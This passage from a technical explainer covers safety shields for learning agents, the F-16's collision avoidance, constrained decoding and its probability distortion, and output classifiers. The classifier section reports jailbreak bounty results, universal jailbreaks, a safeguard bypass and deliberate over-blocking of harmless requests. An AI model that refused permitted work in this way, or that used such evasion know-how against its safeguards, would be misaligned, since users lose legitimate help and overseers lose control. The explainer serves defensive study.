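| Mine, fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Mine, learned agent with a self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| *Seaquest*, learned agent without a shield | 19% | 0% | 0 |
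| *Seaquest*, learned agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| *Seaquest*, learned agent with a shield repaired in advance | 100% | 100% | 75.6 |
| *Seaquest*, learned agent with a self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | 58.8 |

The self-repairing shield restored full compliance with little loss of reward. However, success in the mine means obeying the repaired rules, which allow the water to stay high while there is methane. In *Seaquest*, success means only that the submarine never runs out of oxygen. The repair kept that rule and removed two goals that required reaching divers.

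The change in *Seaquest* also came early enough for a repair to help. A full tank holds 64 units, and the submarine normally uses one per step under water. At 48 units it has been down for at most 16 steps, so it can surface within 16 more, using at most 32 units at the doubled rate. The original shield also permits the submarine to be 15 steps from the surface with 20 units left. If the rate had doubled at that point, the submarine would have needed 30 units to surface, and no repair could have saved it.

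Some assumptions cannot be checked while the system is running. One version of the mine specification requires that high water always be cleared eventually, which is possible only if the methane sometimes disappears for two steps in a row. No finite observation can contradict that assumption, because such a gap might still come later. The software can only warn that there has been no gap for a long time.

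### Learning a backup policy

Goodall and Belardinelli train two policies at the same time, a task policy to maximize reward and a backup policy to minimize the probability of a violation. Before each action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. If the estimate is below that step's limit, εₜ, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The step limits add up to at most ε, so the risk over the whole run is also at most ε. For example, an overall limit of 5% over 100 steps could be divided into 0.05% per step. The proof requires a backup policy that already meets the overall limit from every starting state.

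When the guarantee begins to hold depends on what the designer knows. If the transition probabilities are known, it holds from the first step of training. If the software estimates them, it holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is how far ahead the shield looks, ε′ is an error margin smaller than the step limit, and δ is the accepted chance of error. For 100 states, 4 actions, H = 20, ε′ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.01, this expression is about 1.7 trillion. The agent would also have to try the dangerous actions that often. If the software learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the guarantee holds only in the limit, when learning has converged.

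In the versions that learn, the shield must also look far enough ahead to detect any unacceptable risk. In one task that Brorholt and colleagues used, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small danger at each of 100 steps. With shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and ended up unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. It took the safe road when the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead.

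In grid worlds, Pacman and similar small tasks, the recovery-based shields met the required safety level in almost all cases, and most of the failures were in the larger environments. These results are averages over the last 100 training episodes and ten seeds, so they do not show how many violations occurred early in training, when the guarantee did not yet hold for the shields that learn.

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the recovery-based shield that knows the probabilities with the original risk-budget shield. On a media-streaming task that required 96% safety, the recovery-based shield had a return of −21.4 and a measured safety of 95.1%, while the risk-budget shield had −26.0 and 99.0%. In a grid world with bombs, where the requirement was 99%, the recovery-based shield had 26.3 and 99.7%, while the risk-budget shield had 19.0 and 98.5%. The two safety shortfalls, 95.1% and 98.5%,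 are within sampling error. The risk-budget shield probably had lower returns because its agent must also learn to assign a risk level to every possible next state.

### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which pulled the unconscious student pilot out of his dive in 2016, has an easier modelling problem because engineers know how the aircraft flies and the ground does not move. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

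Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes the trigger rule for the US Air Force. The system uses the aircraft's satellite position and altitude to predict its path, then compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does not react, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 G and then returns control.

The system's first priority is to do no harm, which rules out manoeuvres beyond the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Its second is to avoid interfering with low-level flight, attacks on ground targets, air combat or close formation flying, and its third is to prevent collisions. This order favours intervening late, whereas the water tank's shield blocks any action that could lead to an overflow.

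Tests that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the system failed in 0.2% of cases, the probability of 1,670 successes in a row would be about 3.5%. The tests suggest a low failure rate, at least in the situations the engineers chose to test, but they are far too few to show a rate of one in a billion.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, reports in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count gave 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths caused by F-16s flying into the ground. Checking that estimate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent.

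The system's model also covers only the ground, not other aircraft, for which AFRL and its partners developed a separate system. It relies on the stored map, so it cannot steer away from an obstacle missing from that map. The system overrides a trained pilot, who rarely steers toward the ground deliberately. A learned policy might push against the system's limit far more often, as the filtered drones did with their constraints.

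## What does constrained decoding guarantee about generated text?

A shield can fail when its model of the environment is inaccurate. Constrained decoding needs no such model, because its specification concerns only the text, and the software that enforces the specification also assembles the text. This makes its guarantee easy to prove. But the guarantee covers only the form of the text, and enforcing it changes which valid texts the language model tends to produce.

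### Masking one token at a time

The specification is a formal language L, which is a set of permitted strings. A grammar usually describes it. If x is the text so far, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines the permitted next tokens as

c(x) = {v : there is some text y such that x, v and y joined together form a string in L}.

The decoder permits the end token, which stops generation, only when x is already a complete string in L. Generation then repeats four steps:

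1. The model computes its next-token distribution.
2. The decoder masks every token outside c(x) by setting its probability to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. It samples a token, appends it to x and updates its position in the grammar.

The arithmetic is the same as for masking unsafe actions in reinforcement learning.

The difficulty is computing c(x) quickly. A regular expression is a pattern such as "four digits, a hyphen, two digits", and a finite automaton can track how much of it the text has matched. Each state of the automaton determines which tokens may follow. JSON is a text format in which programs exchange data as named fields. According to *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), the Outlines library compiles a JSON schema into such an automaton.

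A finite automaton cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it would need a new state for every level. Context-free grammars can describe such nesting. To follow one, the decoder uses a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. It adds an entry to the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket.

Two grammars for the same language always permit the same tokens, but Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that one can be far slower to enforce. Their example is the language of all strings of a's and b's. A grammar that adds one letter at a time needs constant work per token. A grammar that builds each string by joining two shorter ones allows many ways to split it, and software that records them all does work proportional to t² at the t-th token.

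### Tokens that do not fit the grammar

A grammar works with symbols such as keywords and numbers, while a model's tokens are pieces of text that may start or end anywhere. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small language for bit operations. Its operators include bvand, bvor and bvlshr, and the model may write "b" and "v" as separate tokens. The parser, which tracks the grammar, advances only when an operator is complete. Until then, a second component, the lexer, records that the unfinished word can still become any of the three.

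A token can also span two symbols, as "({" does. A decoder that checks only the beginning of such a token may accept an invalid ending. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) handle this with "token healing" in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*. The decoder removes the token, stores the part that fitted and requires the next token to begin with that part. The model can then produce "({" again if the grammar allows "{" after "(".

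A program with correct syntax can still be unusable. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) report that only about 6% of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript, a typed programming language, are purely syntactic. The rest break type rules, for example by using text where the program needs a number. Li, Rahili and Zhao therefore track which variables exist at each point and what type each has, and use this record to determine the permitted continuations in sLua, a strictly typed version of the scripting language Lua. By restricting the language further and carefully designing the functions a script may call, they also guarantee that scripts run without errors and terminate. No method can do this for arbitrary programs, because whether a program runs without errors or terminates is undecidable in general.

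### What the proof covers

The guarantee, as Alpay and Senturk state it, is that every output that finishes with the end token is in the language of the grammar. Each permitted token leaves a text that can still be completed, and the decoder permits the end token only when the text is complete. The result holds for any model, even one with random weights, provided the software computes c(x) correctly.

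The proof doesn't cover output that never reaches the end token. A length limit can cut off a JSON object halfway, and a grammar that allows a string of any length also allows the same word to repeat indefinitely. Biagiola and colleagues gave models 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds for each of 159 short programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark. With a type constraint and low sampling randomness, Gemma-2-2B ran out of tokens on 3.4% of its attempts and out of time on 3.0%. Without the constraint, it ran out of tokens on 0.1% and never ran out of time.

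Commercial services that enforce a schema also sometimes return invalid JSON. On 115 tasks with audio sources, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared putting the schema only in the prompt with also passing it to the provider for enforcement. Enforcement raised the share of valid JSON from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. Replies that hit a length limit are one possible cause. A user who sees only the finished service therefore cannot assume that the theorem applies to it.

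Valid text can also be false. In the same benchmark's main test, all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In the enforcement test, accuracy on values was between 17% and 27%, and enforcement changed it by at most 3.3 percentage points. A grammar can require a year to have four digits, but it cannot ensure that the year is correct. If a schema requires a date and does not allow the field to be empty, the model must invent a date when the document contains none.

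Constrained decoding can also let harmful text through, because a field that accepts any string accepts instructions for making a weapon. A designer can write a grammar that excludes particular words, but the model can still express the same content in other words. Constrained decoding therefore protects well against harm only when the set of permitted outputs is small enough for a person to check, such as a list of ten approved commands.

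### How masking distorts probabilities

Suppose a model gives a complete string z the probability p(z), which is the product of its token probabilities. At step t, let αₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens. Masking divides the probability of the token at that step by αₜ. Multiplying over all T steps, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, obtain for every valid string

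q(z) = p(z) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T),

where q(z) is its probability under masking.

An alternative is to let the model generate text without masking and discard every invalid result. A valid string z then has probability p(z)/Z, where Z is the total probability of all valid strings. Since Z is the same for every string, discarding preserves the relative probabilities of valid strings. Masking doesn't preserve them, because the product of the α's differs from string to string.

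Özgü and colleagues show how large the difference can be. A model generates five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Discarding the invalid strings would give each of these 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17.

Under masking, both digits are permitted at the first step, so α₁ = 1. If the first digit is 0, every later digit must also be 0, and the model gives that digit probability 1/2. The other four α's are therefore 1/2 each, and

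q(00000) = (1/32) / (1/2)⁴ = 1/2.

After a first digit of 1, any digit is permitted, so all the α's are 1 and each of the 16 strings that start with 1 keeps its probability of 1/32. Masking moves the 15 invalid strings' total probability of 15/32 to 00000.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, found the same effect in code completion. In their example, a program using the software library PyTorch 2.0 needs a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model assigns 57.44% probability to the old name matrix_rank, which no longer exists, 19.21% to the correct new name linalg.matrix_rank, and 0.20% to matrix_power, which does something else. Masking cannot block the opening "matrix", since matrix_power is a valid name. Once the model has written "matrix_", the decoder blocks "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability, and most of that probability goes to "power". As a result,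 matrix_power ends up with 57.70% and linalg.matrix_rank with 20.12%.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the distortion over whole outputs of Qwen3-8B using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep, the distance between the masked and correct distributions was 0.996. For small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. The bracket case is extreme because, without masking, the model produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

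### Why exact correction is hard

To correct the distortion, the decoder must know how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid result. Let Φ(v) be the probability that the unmasked model, having written the text so far and then v, goes on to complete a valid string. The correct next-token probabilities are proportional to

p(v) · Φ(v).

In the binary example, Φ is 1/16 for a first digit of 0 and 1 for a first digit of 1. The products are 1/32 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17 as required. Plain masking treats Φ as equal for all permitted tokens, and Nie and colleagues prove that masking is exact only when Φ is equal for all of them. They also prove that computing Φ exactly for context-free grammars in general is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of the hardest search problems.

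Estimates of Φ must be most accurate when valid outputs are rare. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, and Φ̄ is the average of Φ over the permitted tokens, the distance from the correct distribution at one step is at most δ/(Φ̄ − δ). With δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.02 when Φ̄ is 0.5, but it rises to 1, the largest possible distance, when Φ̄ is 0.02.

Discarding invalid outputs and trying again needs no estimate, but it would take about ten million attempts per valid string in the bracket example. ASAp, a 2024 method, also retries, but each time it draws an invalid output, it subtracts that output's probability from the model's distribution so that the same error cannot recur. With enough draws it reaches the correct distribution, but *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that it must discover each error separately and becomes slow when there are many.

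AdapTrack backtracks only as far as necessary. In the PyTorch example, finding that "rank" is forbidden lowers the correct probability of the opening "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. The algorithm therefore keeps that opening with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise returns to the start and picks another token. Its relative accuracy gains over plain masking were up to 361% on a synthetic set of completions designed to cause this problem and up to 39% on similar code from real projects. The gains were at most 7.8% on HumanEval and 6.4% on another general programming benchmark, so the distortion probably matters less in ordinary code than the PyTorch example suggests.

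Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model called SHIM to predict Φ. They generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar with the language model and record the parser and lexer states at every token, along with whether the whole output was valid. SHIM learns from these records and adjusts the probabilities of permitted tokens during generation. It never restores a forbidden token, so errors in its predictions do not affect the validity guarantee.

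In tests on grammars for bit operations and database queries, SHIM's full versions had an average Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of the difference between distributions) four to five times lower than masking's and about ten times lower than ASAp's. They took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. ASAp's result shows that a method that is exact in the limit can do worse in the time available than no correction at all.

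### Does masking make answers worse?

An output can follow the model's own distribution and still be wrong, so researchers also measure accuracy directly. They disagree about how much of the loss in accuracy comes from masking.

Reddy and colleagues argue that masking causes most of the loss in accuracy. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 76.0% of the problems correctly in free text, 70.8% when the prompt described a JSON format, and 47.6% when masking was also applied. Across the six models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and masking lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points.

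Their remedy is to have the model write an answer freely first, then generate the structured version under the mask with the draft in its context. The draft makes the required format more probable, which brings the α's closer to 1. It also gives the model room to work through the problem. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both correct and valid on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

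| Model | Format requested in the prompt | Masking alone | Draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 | 15.2 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.3 | 49.4 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 80.9 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.1 | 86.4 | 95.2 |

Averaged over four benchmarks and all six models, drafting raised the score from 32.9% to 43.5%.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach the opposite conclusion about masking. They prove that it cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that the constraint permits, provided the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. This follows from the distortion formula, because every α is at most 1 and dividing by their product cannot lower a valid string's probability. In the binary example, a string that starts with 1 has probability 1/32 with or without masking. Masking does worse only when compared with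 discarding and retrying, which would give the string probability 1/17.

The two results are compatible because they compare different things. The theorem counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, while the MATH500 comparison counts correct answers in any format, including free text that the mask forbids. The theorem also holds the reasoning fixed, whereas a mask that applies from the first token can prevent the model from writing any reasoning. Reddy and colleagues give the example of solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 with a schema whose only field is the final answer. Under the mask, the model returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step. After a draft, it returned the correct answer, 14.

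Masking helped when Nguyen and colleagues held the reasoning fixed. Six models reasoned freely about a task that asks for the last letters of four names, and a second model extracted each answer. Requiring the extracted answer to be exactly four letters raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Constraining the reasoning itself helped less consistently. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually improved mathematics results, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a 2026 competition by 6.6%.

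Other measurements suggest that the effect of masking on performance depends heavily on the model. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 61.5% for free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when masking was added, so most of the loss came from the request. But in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), masking lowered scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, a noisy 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The safest approach is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer, then compare accuracy with and without the mask on the model that will be used.

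Even the field names in a schema can affect accuracy, because the model reads them as part of its own text. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed only the field name "steps", replacing it with an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On GSM8K this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%.

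### Constraints that forbid valid text

A grammar can also be narrower than the language it is meant to describe. Biagiola and colleagues studied this with a TypeScript type checker that does not support some legitimate features, such as calling a function before defining it. Of the 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without constraints and that compiled, the checker rejected 982. In one of these, the model called a function named isPalindrome before defining it. Under the constraint, the model could write only "is" and then had to continue with an existing name, so it called isNaN, which tests whether a value is not a number, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers.

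Six models each solved more HumanEval tasks without this constraint than with it, though for two of them the difference was not significant at the highest level of randomness. With little randomness, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple configuration file format whose syntax a grammar can cover completely, to separate this effect from masking in general. They removed permitted features from the grammar one at a time. The table shows the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference, over ten runs of 100 tasks.

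| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | Comments forbidden | Space before "=" forbidden | All optional spaces forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 28.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 | 15.7 |

The complete grammar greatly helped the smallest model, which often made syntax errors, and made no difference to the largest, which almost never made them. Forbidding a single optional space reduced the largest model's score by 97%, mostly because the model ran out of time. The space doesn't change the meaning of a TOML file, but the models had evidently learned to write it, and forbidding it made them produce text they seldom write. Forbidding comments did no harm, presumably because these tasks rarely call for them. A designer therefore has to check a grammar against what the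 model usually writes as well as the official rules of the format.

### Training a model to fit its grammar

If the grammar cannot be widened, training can bring the model closer to it. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded two models for writing programs that the TypeScript checker accepts, whether or not the programs solved the task. With constrained decoding, Qwen-2.5-32B's score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the constraint. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two scores nearly closed, but only because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%.

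*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) generates training outputs under the grammar and scores them for content without human labels. A frozen copy of the original model scores how probable the output is given the input, and then how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. The first score tends to favour generic text, which the second counteracts. Training on either score alone can leave the model worse than it was before.

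The experiments tested Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translating English into a written form of sign language, classifying scientific texts and finding names in news reports. Training improved results by an average of 9.8 points compared with always taking the most probable permitted token. The largest gain was 22.8 points on BLEU, a translation score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference. The mask remains in place after training, so finished outputs are still guaranteed to be valid, and generation takes no longer than before.

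## How often do output classifiers miss forbidden text or block permitted text?

A grammar cannot distinguish a harmless paragraph from a dangerous one if both are valid strings. To enforce a rule about meaning, a developer needs a program that classifies text by its content, and such programs both miss violations and block permitted text.

### Word lists and patterns

The simplest output filters search for words or names on a word list, or for strings that match a pattern, such as sixteen digits in a row for a payment card number. ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer" is an example. Such a filter makes no errors if the specification forbids only the strings themselves.

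Filters that match fixed strings make errors when a string stands in for a meaning. A filter that blocks "poison" to stop instructions for harming people also blocks first-aid advice for a child who has swallowed a poisonous berry. It passes harmful instructions that say "toxin" instead or are written in German. A pattern for sixteen-digit card numbers blocks a sixteen-digit parcel number and passes a card number written out in words. A longer list of blocked strings misses less forbidden text but blocks more harmless text. Fixed rules therefore work best when the forbidden text is a specific string, such as a password.

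### Training a classifier from written rules

A trained classifier can respond to meaning, but it needs many labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by researchers at Anthropic, describes how to produce these examples from a list of plain-English rules called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the rules permit topics such as explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and forbid topics such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted topics are essential for limiting false refusals because they show the classifier where a forbidden topic stops.

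A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software translates and rephrases these examples and adds simulated attempts to get past the filter. The researchers also mix in harmless text from contractors. When the rules change, they can edit the constitution and generate new data.

They train two classifiers, both language models themselves. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the reply while the model is still writing it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply. The training loss adds up the errors over all the partial replies:

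loss = λ · L_LM + Σ BCE(y, p_k), for k = 1 to T.

Here T is the length of the reply, y is 1 if the full reply is harmful and 0 if not, and p_k is the estimate after k tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p_k for a harmful reply and −log(1 − p_k) for a harmless one. L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight.

In use, a single estimate above the threshold ends the reply. If the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates for three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the reply stops at the second token, even though the third estimate is low. Training therefore shifts gradually from using the estimate at each token to using the highest estimate so far.

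The threshold sets the balance between missing forbidden text and blocking permitted text. The researchers first capped false refusals on three sets of test questions, allowing, for example, at most 0.5 percentage points more on ordinary multi-turn conversations. They then chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks within those caps.

### Tests of the first generation

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 actively took part, for a total of about 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reports met that standard on more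 than six questions. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best tester got answers to six questions across all reports combined.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and refusing that much makes it much easier to block forbidden text. The researchers then built a usable version for chemical weapons alone and tested it on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the training data. The guarded system blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

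The refusal rate also depends on how much the constitution forbids. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic with the prototype's constitution, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### What the 2026 successor changed

The first generation's output classifier processed only the reply, but a reply such as "yes, two tablets every four hours" may be safe or dangerous depending on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which processes the reply together with the prompt. This increased the compute used for classification by half, because a larger model now had to process every reply.

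A cascade brings compute use back down by screening every exchange with a lighter classifier and sending only suspicious ones to a heavier classifier. In the first version, the lighter classifier used a third as much compute as the heavier one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the heavier one uses 1 unit per exchange, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The first stage can raise many false alarms because the second stage can overrule them, but the second stage never sees a harmful exchange that the first one misses.

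The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe. As the model generates a token, it computes many numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total means probable harm. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

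Two changes to training made the probe much more accurate. The first averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm. The second weights each position's loss in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score. An ordinary loss applies the whole reply's label to every position, so when a harmless reply and a harmful one share the same harmless opening, it pushes the opening's score towards 50%. With the weighting, low-scoring positions have little effect on the loss, so the probe can learn that the opening is harmless, while a confident false alarm incurs a large penalty.

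The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the combined score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

Building such a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a business that uses a model through another company's service can filter the text but cannot build a probe. Activations also differ between models, so engineers must train a new probe when the model changes, whereas the safety component in run time assurance can stay the same.

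The researchers compared four systems, including their own rebuilt version of the first generation. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and those answers have at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Testers' attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
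| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system had about 1,736 hours of testing. Its refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, during which it blocked nothing and only recorded what it would have blocked.

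Cost clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the tests found so few high-risk attacks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and bounties changed between tests.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The final system's rate is only about a third lower than that of the rebuilt first-generation system, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

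### A small rate at high volume

A false-refusal rate of 0.38% means that about one harmless query in 260 gets blocked, as United Nations University puts it. What such a rate means in practice depends on how rare harmful requests are. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the filter blocks, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The probability that a blocked request is harmful is then

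rh / (rh + f(1 − h)).

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones would block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks would be correct. Banning every user whose request was blocked would ban about fifty innocent people for each guilty one. If the filter blocked 0.38% of harmless requests, it would block about 38,000 of them, and only one block in 400 would be correct. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter could block only about one in 100,000 harmless requests.

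The chance of a false refusal grows with the length of a task. If an AI agent makes 200 requests, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false refusal, it has about a 9.5% chance of being interrupted at least once. In practice, false refusals cluster among certain users. Most people will never see one, but the error rates on chemistry questions suggest that a chemistry student may see many.

### Why a low miss rate is not a theorem

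The false-refusal rate is estimated from a sample of ordinary traffic and should hold as long as the traffic stays similar. The miss rate can't be estimated reliably this way, because attackers look for inputs on which the classifier fails. If attempts were random draws from a fixed distribution, 100,000 attempts without a success would put the true rate below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. But a strategy that nobody tried can work almost every time.

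Testers in the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade made 569,000 attempts, and no single attack obtained answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though with substantial effort. In the first generation, nobody fully defeated the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. The rebuilt version was set to refuse about 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, and testers found four attacks on it that obtained half-detailed answers to every question, taking 27 hours each on average.

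A filter that sometimes fails can still be useful. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a model in which an attacker needs help with many steps in a row and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If there are ten steps and they are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The steps are not independent under a universal jailbreak, because a method that gets the first answer probably gets the rest, so the testers mainly looked for universal jailbreaks. Evading a filter can also make the answers worse. Two attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between these results suggests that other attacks might lower accuracy by even less.

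The classifier's error rate does not include mistakes in the surrounding software. During the prototype's test, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software flaw that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. For some rules, there is a proof that no filter can avoid error.

### Deployed classifiers in late 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because it is a share of sessions instead of single queries and the rules forbid far more. Participants in an external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute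 made progress towards one in a short initial test.

When a classifier triggers, an older and less capable model usually answers instead, much as a shield substitutes a safe action. If the classifier blocks a permitted request by mistake, the user therefore usually gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. The substitution complicated independent tests of the model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who used Anthropic's own apps had to search the logs to find out which model had answered, and those who used the programming interface got outright refusals.

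Many of the false refusals were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes small evasions less likely to reach harmful content. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding work more often. SC Media quotes an IBM security researcher who found that the model refused even to read a blog post, and another expert said that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

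Anthropic also initially hid one set of safeguards, which covered work on developing advanced language models. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explains that a visible filter has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and make few false refusals. Anthropic then called hiding the safeguards a mistake and made them visible too.

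The number of blocks has since fallen sharply. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions with the September release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that November's Fable 5.2 has about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

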